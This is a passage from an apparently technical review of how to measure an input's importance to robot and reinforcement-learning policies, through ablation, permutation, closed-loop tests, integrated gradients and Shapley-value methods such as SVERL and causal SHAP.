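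Kousar and Zia controlled for the size of the disturbance more directly. On 50,000 images, they replaced the output of one block of an image classifier with its average, then repeated the test with the components of that disturbance shuffled, which kept its size and location the same. In the smallest MambaVision model, replacing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The average difference between the real and shuffled disturbances was close to zero, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016 points. Any disturbance of that size would therefore have caused most of the average damage. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, the same comparison showed differences of up to 4.2 points, so the control can detect an effect when there is one.

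A similar control for a policy with continuous inputs reverses the sign of randomly chosen entries in the change x′_G − x_G. This keeps the size of each entry, but the inputs whose changes are reversed no longer take their intended replacement values. If the effect stays the same, the policy may be reacting to the size of the change more than to the particular values.

### Training seeds and intervals over episodes

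Policies trained on the same data can behave identically but differ internally. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 policies to imitate the same taxi driver, changing only the random seed. COOL-MC showed that 82 of them behaved identically and always completed five jobs, but their gradient-based rankings of the ten inputs differed. In the 21 policies listed in the paper, the vertical position of the passenger's destination ranked anywhere from sixth to ninth. The top of the ranking varied less, and fuel was always second or third.

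Gross and colleagues then gave five of the identical policies a longer task, with seven jobs to complete instead of five. The policies' probabilities of success were 0, 1, 0, 0.176 and 0.94. Ablation effects could vary just as much between seeds, because replaced inputs, like the longer task, can be unfamiliar to a policy. A claim about a training method or a task, rather than one finished policy, therefore needs results from several seeds and a report of the spread between them.

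For a single policy, the uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of episodes. Suppose an experimenter records 20 episodes of 500 steps and finds a flip rate of 10%. Treating the 10,000 decisions as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±0.6 percentage points. If flips within an episode have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the true interval is about ±4.2 points, seven times as wide.

The bootstrap can account for this by resampling whole episodes. The experimenter draws 20 episodes at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and recalculates the flip rate. After about 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. Using the same draws for freezing and permuting gives an interval for the difference between their flip rates. Exact methods such as Gross's avoid this sampling error, though they don't remove the differences between training seeds.

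With few episodes, an interval can be wide enough to contain zero even if the group has an effect. To claim that a group has no meaningful effect, the experimenter should choose a margin in advance and check that the whole interval lies inside it. Kousar and Zia chose a margin of 0.10 percentage points, partly because the damage from one block typically varied by about 0.05 points between shuffles. For a policy, repeatedly permuting an input made of random numbers could help set the margin.

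## From single decisions to whole episodes

In a running episode, one changed decision affects the ones after it. Suppose an experimenter freezes the spacecraft's count of inspected points, and the policy fires a thruster it would normally have left off. From the next step onwards, the position and velocity readings differ from those of a normal run, and the arrow may soon point to a different cluster. The policy then acts on these changed inputs, even though the experimenter froze only the count.

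The immediate effect of a replacement is the change in the action while the state stays the same. The total effect is the change in return when the policy acts on the replaced inputs and the environment responds. How much the two differ depends partly on how much the environment responds. In the share-trading test, for instance, the policy's trades changed its later cash and holdings but not the historical prices.

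### How feedback corrects or amplifies a change

Suppose a robot walks along a path two metres wide that slopes down on both sides of its centre line. Let y be the robot's distance from the centre in centimetres. At each step the slope pushes the robot 10% further out and the policy shifts it sideways by a = −0.6y, so the next distance is 1.1y − 0.6y = 0.5y. The robot earns 1 for every step it finishes on the path, up to 200, and the episode ends if it falls off.

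First, suppose the robot is at the centre and receives a single false reading of 100 cm. The policy shifts it by 60 cm. The readings are correct again from the next step, so the robot's distance from the centre halves each step and falls below 1 cm after six more steps. The immediate effect is 60 cm, but the robot still earns 200, so the total effect on return is zero.

Suppose the robot is 1 cm from the centre and the experimenter freezes its reading at zero for the rest of the episode. The first action changes by only 0.6 cm, but the policy no longer counters the slope. Its distance from the centre grows by 10% at each step, and the robot falls off on the 49th step with a return of 48. The immediate effect is a hundred times smaller than in the first case, but the total effect is a loss of 152 of return.

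The value loss Q(o, a) − Q(o, a′) connects the two kinds of effect. If Q is exact, this loss is the total effect of replacing the group for one step and then restoring it. If the replacement lasts for the whole episode, the expected loss of return is the sum of these one-step losses over the states that the altered run reaches. Let V(s_t) be the return the normal policy would still earn from the state at step t. On average, each one-step loss equals V(s_t) minus the next reward and minus V(s_{t+1}). When the losses are added, every V except the first cancels, which leaves the normal return minus the rewards the robot received in the altered run.

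An open-loop test uses the states of a normal run instead. In that run the robot stays within 1 cm of the centre, where freezing a single reading causes no loss, so the one-step losses add up to zero. In the altered run, the first 48 losses are also zero because the normal policy could still bring the robot back. The whole loss of 152 comes at the last step, when the robot is 97 cm from the centre and needs a shift of 58 cm.

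Comparing the two runs' actions step by step would miss this. At the edge of the path the frozen policy outputs a shift of zero, and at the same step of the normal run, near the centre, the policy also outputs almost zero. It is better to pass each observation from the altered run through the policy twice, with and without the replacement, and execute only the action from the replaced input. The difference between the runs then splits into two parts:

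change in action = (replaced input − true input, both in the altered run) + (true input in the altered run − normal run),

where each term stands for the action that the policy chooses. At the edge, the first part is +58 cm and the second is −58 cm, so they cancel. The first part is the immediate effect in the robot's current state, and the second comes from the robot being in a different place.

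### Permuting during a running episode

A shuffle needs all of a group's values at the start, but the later observations of a running episode don't exist yet, so the experimenter has to record donors beforehand.

1. Run the policy normally and save the group's values, with their episode and step numbers.
2. Start a new episode and choose donors from the saved values by a fixed rule. Use a separate random seed for this, so that drawing donors doesn't change the environment's own randomness.
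3. At each step, insert the donor's value and take every other input from the current state.
4. Execute the action, and at the end compare the return with that of a normal episode from the same starting conditions.

Taking donors from earlier in the running episode wouldn't work as well, because the first step would have no donor and later donors would come from a run the replacement had already altered.

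The experimenter also needs a rule for episodes that run longer than their donor episodes. If the altered spacecraft is still inspecting at step 900 but its donor episode ended at step 600, holding the donor's last value freezes the input from then on instead of permuting it. Switching to a second donor keeps the values varying but adds a jump. Matching donors by step number also becomes less meaningful as the runs diverge, because step 400 may come late in the donor's inspection and early in the altered one.

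The permuted group still follows its marginal distribution from normal runs, but the distribution of the other inputs depends on the altered run, so the experimenter can't fix the counterfactual distribution in advance. This is a particular problem for conditional replacement, because the model that predicts the group was fitted to normal observations and may have to make predictions from observations unlike any of them.

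For a memoryless policy, using one donor episode throughout has the same expected open-loop effect as drawing a new donor at each step, but the closed-loop effects can differ. Suppose each replaced reading pushes a robot off course by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 cm, and nothing corrects the drift. With a new donor at each step, the pushes partly cancel, and the drift after 100 steps has a standard deviation of √100 = 10 cm. With a single donor whose reading barely changes, the pushes are nearly identical and add up to a drift with a standard deviation of about 100 cm.

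### Black and held camera images

Suh and colleagues compared their two camera faults, the all-black frame and the held frame, in closed loop.

They tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movement commands. Both models learned by imitation, and they were fine-tuned on 1,693 recorded episodes. Each model was trained once with arm-state input and once without it. This input consists of eight numbers that give the gripper's position and orientation and the positions of its two fingers.

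The simulated arm has a scene camera, which shows the whole tabletop, and a wrist camera. Each condition covers 450 episodes, with 15 starting states for each of 30 tasks. The fault affects one camera from the first observation onwards. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the arm completed its task.

| Policy | Normal | Scene black | Scene held | Wrist black | Wrist held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
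| π0.5 with arm state | 93.1 | 28.9 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 3.6 |
| π0.5 without arm state | 94.4 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| GR00T with arm state | 98.7 | 51.6 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| GR00T without arm state | 97.1 | 34.4 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A held image hurt performance at least as much as a black one in every comparison, although it contains more information. The first frame correctly shows where the objects start, but it also shows the arm in its starting position even after the arm has moved, and the policy can act on this false information.

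When the wrist image is held, movement commands stay close to normal at first, but by steps 50 to 79 they point in directions almost unrelated to the normal ones. The autocorrelation formula for held readings predicts such a delay, but here the arm's own movement also helps make the image out of date. Testing single decisions just after the fault would make the held image seem almost harmless.

With a black wrist image, π0.5 and GR00T, both with arm-state input, usually failed, even though their median cosine similarity to normal commands over steps 50 to 79 was still 0.74 and 0.76, respectively. One reason may be that cosine similarity compares the direction of commands and does not account for their size. On the ten tasks of the Spatial suite, a black wrist image reduced the average size of GR00T's commands from 0.80 to 0.53. The similarity measure also compares commands from two separate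 runs, so it reflects both the policy's response to the false image and its response to the arm's new position.

The arm's behavior differed greatly in ways that success rates don't show. The next table covers 150 episodes per condition for π0.5 with arm-state input on the Spatial suite.

| Outcome | Normal | Wrist black | Wrist held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with success | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
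| Steps in contact with something other than the target | 2.0% | 1.4% | 19.5% |
| Episodes that moved another object more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Episodes with a force above 100 newtons for at least five steps | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% |
| Episodes in which a joint exceeded its speed limit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

GR00T exceeded a joint speed limit in 3.3% of episodes with a black wrist image and in 82.0% with a held one. So for both policies the black image mostly led to ineffective movement, and the held image often led to violent movement.

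When the fault began after the gripper had closed, the order reversed for dropped objects. Without arm-state input, π0.5 dropped the object in 28.7% of episodes with a black wrist image and 6.7% with a held one, and GR00T did so in 42.7% and 6.7%. The policies with arm-state input dropped far fewer objects, and the differences between black and held images were too small to be clear.

The total effect also depends on when the replacement starts. When the wrist image was replaced only after the gripper closed, π0.5 with arm-state input succeeded in 77.3% of Spatial episodes with a black image and 69.3% with a held image. Holding the scene image from that stage still reduced success to 6.7%.

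Suh and colleagues also tried a third constant as a possible repair, the average of the network's internal representation over normal images. They substituted it for the representation of the faulty image as soon as a program detected the fault. The table gives the success of π0.5 with arm-state input on the Spatial suite. The last column has two figures because the team tested the repair on both black and held images.

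| Camera | Black | Held | Average representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 22.7% | 6.0% | 64.7% and 68.0% |
| Wrist | 23.3% | 0.0% | 24.0% and 26.0% |

Replacing the scene image with black suggests that the policy can rarely work without this camera, but replacing it with the average representation suggests that the policy usually can. Much of the damage from black and held scene images must therefore come from the replacement itself rather than the missing view. For the wrist camera, success stayed at or below 26% with all three constants, which is much stronger evidence that the policy relies on this camera.

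The original policy relied heavily on the wrist camera, although these tasks often don't require it. When Suh and colleagues retrained the policy with the wrist image blacked out in 20% of training samples, the new policy succeeded in 73.3% of episodes with a black wrist image.

The team repeated part of the test on a physical robot, with a π0.5 policy they trained on 100 demonstrations of putting a block in a bowl. The policy succeeded in all ten normal trials, in nine with a black scene image, in five with a held scene image, and in none with a black or held wrist image. With held images, the simulated arm had come closer to its joint limits, but the physical arm did not do so consistently.

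### Replacing an input during one phase

An input may matter at one stage of a task and not at another. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) measured this on 30 simulated tasks for OpenVLA-OFT, another imitation-trained robot policy.

1. Run the policy normally until it completes the task, and save this run as the reference.
2. Divide the reference run into phases at the points where the arm's actions change abruptly. The policy outputs eight actions at a time, so move each boundary to the nearest step at which it receives a new observation.
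3. Treat each combination of a phase and an input group as one block. The groups are the scene camera, the wrist camera, the arm state and the instruction.
4. Restart from the same initial state and replace the inputs in the chosen blocks. Take every other input from the current state of the altered run, not from the reference run.
5. Continue to the end of the episode and record whether the arm completed the task.

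In step 4, an early replacement can affect later observations. But the phase boundaries stay at the same step numbers, so if a replacement slows the arm, the "grasping" phase may begin while the arm is still approaching the object.

The main replacement freezes an input at a reference value. Camera images become the average image for the group of tasks, the arm state becomes its average, and the instruction becomes an empty string. Kim and Park then compute a Shapley value for each block by restoring the blocks one at a time in 128 random orders and averaging the changes in success. A task with five phases has 20 blocks, so this takes 128 × 21 = 2,688 episodes.

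In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input group changed at least once between neighbouring phases, which a single score for the whole episode would not show. In the ten tasks of the Goal suite, for example, the instruction mattered most at the beginning, while the wrist camera and the arm state became more important later.

Kim and Park compared their ranking with static action perturbation, which ranks blocks by how much replacing them changes the immediate action. They replaced the one to five highest-ranked blocks and measured how much success fell in new episodes. They also tested keeping only the highest-ranked blocks and replacing the rest. Higher scores are better in both columns.

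| Ranking method | Replacing the top blocks | Keeping only the top blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values from closed-loop success | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Loss of success when replacing one block alone | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

The closed-loop ranking clearly beat the immediate ranking on both measures. The comparison somewhat favours the closed-loop ranking, because the test uses the same outcome and replacement as that ranking. On the first measure, the immediate ranking still achieved about three-quarters of the closed-loop ranking's improvement over chance. Immediate effects are therefore a useful first guide when running thousands of episodes is impractical. Replacing one block at a time in closed loop did nearly as well as the full method on the first measure, with far fewer episodes.

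To check whether the choice of replacement mattered, Kim and Park repeated the ranking with uniform grey images, blurred images and random noise. The rank correlations between replacements ranged from 0.734 to 0.816, and the three highest-ranked blocks overlapped by 86% to 93%. Part of this agreement arises because only the camera image replacements varied, while the arm state and instruction were treated the same way each time. Kim and Park did not test held images or real images from other episodes. Suh and colleagues found a large gap between black and held images, so the ranking might change with those replacements.

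Later inputs can also make up for the loss of earlier ones. For each pair of blocks, Kim and Park compared success rates with both blocks intact, only the earlier one replaced, only the later one replaced, and both replaced. For 1,046 pairs that appeared redundant, restoring the later block raised success by 2.5 percentage points when the earlier block was intact and by 8.2 points when the earlier block was replaced. Some of this difference is guaranteed because they selected the pairs for it. When they retested 38 of the redundant pairs in new episodes, the difference averaged 6.6 points, compared with almost none for control pairs, so at least some of the redundancy is real.

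The arm's path is a poor indicator of this kind of compensation. After an early replacement in the redundant pairs, the gripper's average distance from its reference path grew from 2.4 to 10.5 cm. But in 62.5% of cases the later input helped restore success without bringing the arm back towards that path, which is possible because there is often more than one way to pick up an object.

### Matching demonstrations but failing the task

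A policy can do well on recorded observations and still fail when it controls the robot. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Let It Be Simple* with policies that learned from demonstrations to output ten arm movements at a time. Without arm-state input, the policy's errors on recorded demonstrations were 0.93 to 1.03 times those of the full policy, so the input seemed unnecessary by this open-loop measure.

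In closed loop, removing the arm state lowered success from 99.6% to 18.2% on the Object suite and from 85.2% to 2.0% on the Long suite, which has longer tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that the camera images usually reveal the arm's position in these fixed scenes, which would explain the good open-loop results. But the open-loop test can't measure what the policy does after drifting from the demonstrated movements, because every recorded observation comes from a demonstration that was going well.

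The no-state policy might have failed because it led the arm into hopeless positions, or because it couldn't finish the task even from good ones. To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues saved the simulator's state shortly before the grasp in successful runs of the full policy and in failed runs of the no-state policy. They then ran each policy from both kinds of saved state, 36 times per combination.

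| Policy that continues | From successful full-policy runs | From failed no-state runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 100.0% | 94.4% |
| No-state | 38.9% | 5.6% |

The full policy nearly always recovered from the states in which the no-state policy had failed. Starting from a good state helped the no-state policy, but it still usually failed. The 5.6% is probably lower than it would be for typical states, because the researchers chose runs in which the no-state policy had already failed.

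Chen and colleagues don't say explicitly whether they retrained the policy without arm state or removed that input from a trained policy. They suggest that arm state makes the relationship between observations and actions "explicit and easy to learn", which points to retraining. If so, the results don't measure how much the full policy relies on arm state. They still show that a close match with demonstrations can't replace a closed-loop test.

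### Success with the wrong instruction

*DERAIL* (2026) tested five imitation-trained robot policies in closed loop and found that the robot could often complete its task even when its instruction was replaced. Each test changed one input group for the whole episode, by replacing every camera image with a single uniform colour, replacing the instruction with "remain still", or holding the arm state at its first value. Each result covers 2,000 episodes from 40 tasks, and an episode counts as a success if the robot completes its original task. The success rates with unchanged inputs come from earlier publications, and two of the policies have no separate arm-state input.

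| Policy | Normal | "Remain still" | Arm state held | Uniform images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 60.3% | 41.7% | 0.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 19.3% | 7.9% | 1.7% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 55.6% | – | 1.9% |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6% | 46.0% | 86.6% | 0.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 58.7% | – | 0.1% |

These policies do rely on their instructions when the scene doesn't identify the task. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks use the same scene, so only the instruction tells the robot which one to perform. Success in this suite fell to between 1.6% and 12.8%. In the other suites, the objects and their arrangement often reveal the task. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96.2% of Object episodes but only 9.2% of Goal episodes. The policy that Chen and colleagues tested without an instruction showed a similar pattern, succeeding in 97.2% of Object episodes and 8.8% of Goal episodes.

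Success rates can also misrepresent what the robot was doing. When the instruction was "remain still", some policies competently carried out a different task from the original one, which counts as a failure. With uniform images, π0 and π0.5 succeeded in about 7% of Goal episodes. The researchers watched these episodes and saw the arm keep drifting in nearly the same direction. It sometimes bumped into the stove knob, which completed the task of turning on the stove.

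A further experiment tested whether the policy didn't know what "remain still" meant. The researchers trained OpenVLA-OFT on 100 recordings of a motionless arm with that instruction, along with 50 ordinary demonstrations. They let it begin a normal task and changed the instruction to "remain still" after 5 to 25 steps. Over the next 100 steps, the gripper on average travelled 41 cm and finished 23 cm from where it was when the instruction changed. In all 50 runs, it finished more than 10 cm away.

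*DERAIL* attributes this to the images. In demonstrations, a gripper close to an object almost always goes on to grasp it, so the policy has learned to continue. Each further movement towards the object produces another image of a task in progress, which could strengthen the habit. An instruction that determines the robot's behaviour at the start of an episode may therefore have much less influence once the robot is moving.

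### Practice at recovering from mistakes

The robot policies in all four studies learned from demonstrations, which may contain few examples of recovering from a mistake. A policy trained by reinforcement learning acts throughout training, so it often has to continue from its own mistakes. This practice could help it correct the errors caused by a replaced input, reducing the total effect.

A policy may not recover from the effects of a replaced input, however. One of Kim and Ha's hopping robots, trained by reinforcement learning, lost most of its reward when random values replaced its horizontal position. Their test measured only reward, so we can't tell whether the false positions disrupted each hop directly or gradually led the robot into postures from which it couldn't recover. Running the policy on both the true and the replaced input at every step would distinguish these explanations.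 In the first case, the immediate effect on the action would be large from the start, while in the second it could stay small until the robot was close to falling.

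## The replacements that attribution scores assume

Computing an attribution score often means running the trained policy on replaced inputs. The score then depends on the replacement values as well as the policy, just as an ablation effect does.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 methods for explaining models differ in only three choices: how to remove inputs, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the results for each input. The paper developed this account for supervised models, but it applies to any function that can run with some inputs removed. Occlusion, for example, sets part of an image to zero and records the change in the output, so it is an open-loop freezing test.

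The table matches the main ways of removing inputs to tests on a policy.

| What fills in for the removed inputs | A method that does this | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or another constant | Occlusion | Freezing at a reference value |
| Recorded values, all from the same observation | KernelSHAP | Permuting a group's columns together |
| Recorded values, each drawn separately | Quantitative Input Influence | Permuting each column separately |
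| Uniform random values | Interactions Method for Explanation (2010 version) | Kim and Ha's random sensor readings |
| Values plausible given the inputs that remain | SAGE | Conditional replacement |
| Nothing, because a separate model is trained without them | Shapley Net Effects | Retraining |

Covert and colleagues don't count blurring an image as removal, because large objects such as mountains are still visible. Plain gradients aren't in the table either, because they measure the response to an infinitely small change and remove nothing.

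### Which output a score explains

An attribution score divides a single number among the inputs, so the experimenter has to choose which number to explain. For continuous actions, it could be the thrust along one axis. For discrete actions, it could be the probability of one action, the estimated value of that action, or the return.

Numeric action labels are unsuitable for averaging. If left, straight and right are labelled 0, 1 and 2, the average of left and right is straight. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, therefore use action probabilities instead of averaging over separate actions.

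When the score is a gradient, using probabilities has a drawback, because the gradient shrinks as the policy becomes more certain. Suppose a policy brakes with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = βx + γz. The gradient of p with respect to x is βp(1 − p), which is 0.25β when p is 0.5 but about 0.01β when p is 0.99, so the same input scores about 25 times lower. For a policy that acts whenever x + z is above zero, the gradient of the decision is zero everywhere except at the threshold. The gradient of x + z with respect to x is 1 in every state, whether or not a small change could flip the decision.

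### Gradients and integrated gradients

If f is the output being explained, the gradient score of input i is ∂f/∂x_i, the rate at which f changes with x_i. In the linear policy a = βx + γz, the score of x is β.

Multiplying the gradient by x − c estimates how much f would fall if x were frozen at c. The estimate is exact for the linear policy but can be badly wrong for others. If a policy brakes with force x² and x is 3, freezing x at 0 lowers the force by 9, but the gradient at x = 3 is 6, so the estimate is 6 × 3 = 18.

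Integrated gradients avoid this error by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline observation c to the actual observation x:

IG_i = (x_i − c_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (c + α(x − c)) dα.

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual observation. In practice, a program averages the gradient at a few dozen points along the line. For the braking policy with c = 0, the gradient at each point is 2αx. Its average is x, so the score is x × x = 9, which is the correct change.

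In the linear policy, the gradient with respect to x is β all along the line, so the score is

IG_x = β(x − c).

Freezing x at c changes the action by β(c − x), which is the attribution score with the opposite sign. The score measures how much the real reading adds to the action compared with the constant, and freezing removes that amount.

For any smooth policy, the scores of all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(c), the effect of freezing every input at its baseline. But the score of one input is guaranteed to match the effect of freezing it alone only if the policy is a sum of separate functions, one for each input. For example, if the policy multiplies its two inputs, a = xz, and both baselines are zero, integrated gradients give each input a score of xz/2, but freezing either one removes the whole action, xz.

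Points along the line may also be observations that never occur, even when both endpoints are real. For example, a contact sensor that only reads 0 or 1 would read 0.5 halfway between a foot on the ground and a foot in the air.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a result among the players who produced it together. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has two. Any two parties together have a majority. If the parties join one at a time in random order, the second to join always creates the majority. Each party is second in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, even though C has only two seats.

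For a policy, the players are the inputs. Let v(C) be the output when only the inputs in the set C have their real values. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φ_i = Σ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! × [v(C with i added) − v(C)],

where the sum covers every set C that excludes i, and |C| is the number of inputs in it. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in C come before i.

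Shapley values are the only scores that meet four conditions. They add up to the total change in output from removing every input. Two inputs that always contribute equally get equal scores, and an input that never changes the output gets zero. The scores for a weighted sum of two outputs are the same weighted sum of their separate scores. But these conditions assume that v, the output for each subset of inputs, is already defined. They don't determine how to replace the missing inputs, and different replacement rules can give the same policy different scores.

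If the missing inputs come from a single baseline c, then v(C) = f(x_C, c_rest), and each difference in the sum is the effect of freezing input i, possibly with other inputs frozen too. The ordinary freezing test keeps all the other inputs at their real values. In the linear policy, the other inputs don't change the effect of freezing x, so the Shapley value of x is again β(x − c).

The policy that uses the median of three altimeters behaves differently. Suppose the altimeters read 100.1, 100.2 and 100.3 metres, and the baseline is zero.

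| Altimeter reading | Effect of freezing it alone | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100.1 m | 0 | 0 | 33.4 |
| 100.2 m | 0.1 | 100.2 | 33.4 |
| 100.3 m | 0.1 | 0 | 33.4 |

All three columns use the same constant. As before, the other two altimeters compensate for a frozen one. Integrated gradients scales all three readings down together, which keeps them in the same order. The middle altimeter therefore determines the output at every point and gets all the credit. The Shapley values treat the altimeters as they treated the three parties. An engineer who wants to know whether the aircraft can fly with one broken altimeter needs the freezing column.

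### Averaging before or after squaring

KernelSHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values, fills in missing inputs with values from recorded observations, called background data. These observations serve as donors, as in a permutation test, and v(C) is the average output over all of them.

Permuting x in the linear policy changes the action by β(x′ − x), where x′ is the donor's value. The average signed change over donors is β(μ − x), where μ is the mean of x. Freezing x at μ has the same effect. The Shapley value is therefore β(x − μ), or βx when the mean is zero.

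The squared effects don't match, however. If x has variance 1, the mean squared Shapley value is β², the same as the mean squared action change from freezing x at its mean. Permuting x gives 2β² because the test squares the change for each donor before averaging. The Shapley value is already an average over donors, so squaring it leaves out the variation among donors, which contributes the other β².

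This difference is easy to miss because Covert and colleagues list KernelSHAP and permutation tests under the same removal rule. Their general formula averages the outputs over donors before measuring the loss, whereas a permutation test normally measures the loss for each donor separately.

For a nonlinear policy, even the signed effects can disagree. In the braking example, suppose the force is x² and x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. At a moment when x is 1, the force equals its average over donors, so the Shapley value from background data is zero. This zero means only that the policy is braking with its average force. Freezing x at its mean at that moment lowers the force from 1 to 0, and permuting x gives a mean squared action change of 2.

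Shapley values with conditional replacement bring in the correlation ρ between the inputs. For the linear policy with normally distributed inputs, they give

φ_x = βx + ½ρ(γx − βz).

If the policy ignores x (β = 0) and ρ = 0.9, x still gets a score of 0.45γx. The dispute over marginal and conditional replacement described earlier is about whether an unused input should get credit for the information it carries.

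### Scores for a group

An experimenter can score an input group by adding up its members' scores or by treating the whole group as one player. The two methods agree for integrated gradients, because the group's inputs move along the same line either way, but they can differ for Shapley values.

The Shapley values of two of the three altimeters add up to about 67 metres. Treating the two as a single player raises their combined value to about 100 metres, because together they can set the median without the third. That value is close to the effect of freezing both, which lowers the output from 100.2 metres to zero.

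Grouping inputs can also lower their combined score. Suppose a policy outputs 1 only if three inputs all have their real values, and 0 otherwise. Each input has a Shapley value of 1/3, so two of them add up to 2/3. If those two are grouped as a single player, the group and the third input each get 1/2.

Treating a group as one player keeps its members consistent with each other, as moving its columns together does in a permutation test. It also reduces the number of sets to evaluate, from 2,048 for the spacecraft's eleven separate inputs to 32 for five groups (position, velocity, count, Sun angle and arrow).

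Summaries over many observations can also mislead if they drop the signs of the scores too early. In the earlier policy a = x₁ − x₂, the two readings are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. With a baseline of zero, the scores are x₁ and −x₂, which nearly cancel. The average absolute values of the two scores add up to 1.60, but the average absolute value of their sum is only 0.36. To compare a group's score with the effect of replacing the whole group, the experimenter should add the signed scores at each observation before taking absolute values.

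### SVERL and the difference between behaviour and return

Some earlier studies applied Shapley values to an agent's value estimate to explain how well it performs. The 2023 paper by Beechey and colleagues uses a small grid to show why this fails. The grid has two rows of two squares, and the goal is above the top row. Each move gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal adds 10, so the return is 9 from the top row and 8 from the bottom. The best move from every square is north.

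If the agent's position is unknown, the predicted return is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the bottom row lowers the prediction to 8, so the vertical position gets a Shapley value of −0.5 there. But the agent would go north whatever value it read for its vertical position, so freezing or permuting that input would change neither its actions nor its return.

Their alternative is SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning). The 2025 theory treats behaviour, outcomes and predictions as separate outputs to explain, each of which needs its own definition of v(C).

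- For behaviour, v(C) is the average probability of an action over the states that the policy normally visits, counting only states that match the current one on the inputs in C.
- For outcomes, v(C) is the expected return if the agent acts on those average probabilities whenever it is in the current state and acts normally everywhere else.
- For predictions, v(C) is the average value estimate over the matching states.

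This is conditional replacement, although Beechey and colleagues also allow the marginal kind.

A car that follows two road signs illustrates the theory. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. At the first junction, both turns lead to the goal by routes of equal length. At the second junction, a right turn takes the car off the map and ends the trip. The rewards are the same as in the grid. The table gives the scores for the turn the car takes.

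| Junction | Behaviour: direction | Behaviour: distance | Return: direction | Return: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

At the first junction, the sign determines the turn but doesn't affect the return. At the second, a car that couldn't read the sign would turn at random and earn 9 or −1, averaging 4. Reading the sign therefore adds 5 to the average return there, which the two inputs share equally.

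The equal shares depend on the replacement rule. Either the direction or the distance is enough to identify the junction, so conditional replacement gives them equal scores even if the policy uses only the direction. Beechey and colleagues also calculate scores for a car that follows the arrow and turns at random when it can't see one. At both junctions, the direction gets a behaviour score of 0.5 and the distance gets zero. Marginal replacement would give the same scores for a policy that uses only the direction.

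Outcome scores also don't measure the total effect of a sensor that stays broken, because the agent loses information only in the state being explained. The robot on the sloping path can recover from one missed correction near the centre, so its position reading would have an outcome score of about zero there, even though freezing that reading for the whole episode makes the robot fall off.

Beechey and colleagues prove that each input's signed SVERL behaviour scores average exactly zero over the states that the policy visits, because each score measures a departure from average behaviour. In the linear policy, for example, βx averages zero when x does. A ranking over many states therefore has to use absolute or squared scores. The average outcome score is generally not zero, but Beechey and colleagues leave open whether it is useful.

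Exact SVERL scores take a lot of computation. The theory paper's largest example, Minesweeper on a four-by-four board, has about 175,000 states and 16 inputs, which form 65,536 possible sets. One explanation can therefore require more than 11 billion terms. In one position, the clue that located the second mine got the highest score for both the action and the return, as a player would expect.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) replaces the exact sums with trained networks. Its procedure for behaviour has three steps.

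1. Record states while the policy runs. For each state, hide a random set of inputs by giving them a value that never occurs in real observations.
2. Train a network to predict the policy's action probabilities from the visible inputs. Several states can look the same once some inputs are hidden, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, which is v(C).
3. Train a second network to output the Shapley values for any state, using v(C) from the first network. Then adjust the scores so that they add up to the correct total.

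The hidden value acts as a neutral code, but the first network has learned that it means "unknown". The original policy never receives it. Beechey and Şimşek prove that both networks give exact answers if they are flexible enough and training finds the best solution. Neither condition is guaranteed in practice, so part of a score may come from errors in the networks.

Return is harder to approximate because each pair of a state and a set of hidden inputs defines a slightly different policy, with its own expected return. Beechey and Şimşek train one value network that takes the state and the set as additional inputs, instead of solving billions of separate problems.

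### Causal order in a lever-pulling robot

KernelSHAP leaves out indirect effects, such as how moving a robot's joints changes its distance from an object. Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, compared it with causal SHAP, which includes them. They tested a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation to move a lever to a target angle, and ran it on a physical robot arm for 15 episodes.

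The policy receives eight inputs: three joint angles, the gripper opening, the horizontal and vertical distances to the lever, the lever's angle and the target angle. Its four outputs move the three joints and open or close the gripper.

Causal SHAP requires the experimenter to list the inputs in causal order. Remman and colleagues put the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper opening and distances, and finally the lever's angle. When the method sets a joint angle to its real value, it draws the later inputs from values that would follow from that angle. Setting a distance doesn't change the joint angles, because they come earlier in the order.

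The linear policy shows what this does to the scores. Suppose x causes z, so that raising x by 1 raises z by ρ on average. The causal scores are

φ_x = βx + ½γρx and φ_z = γz − ½γρx.

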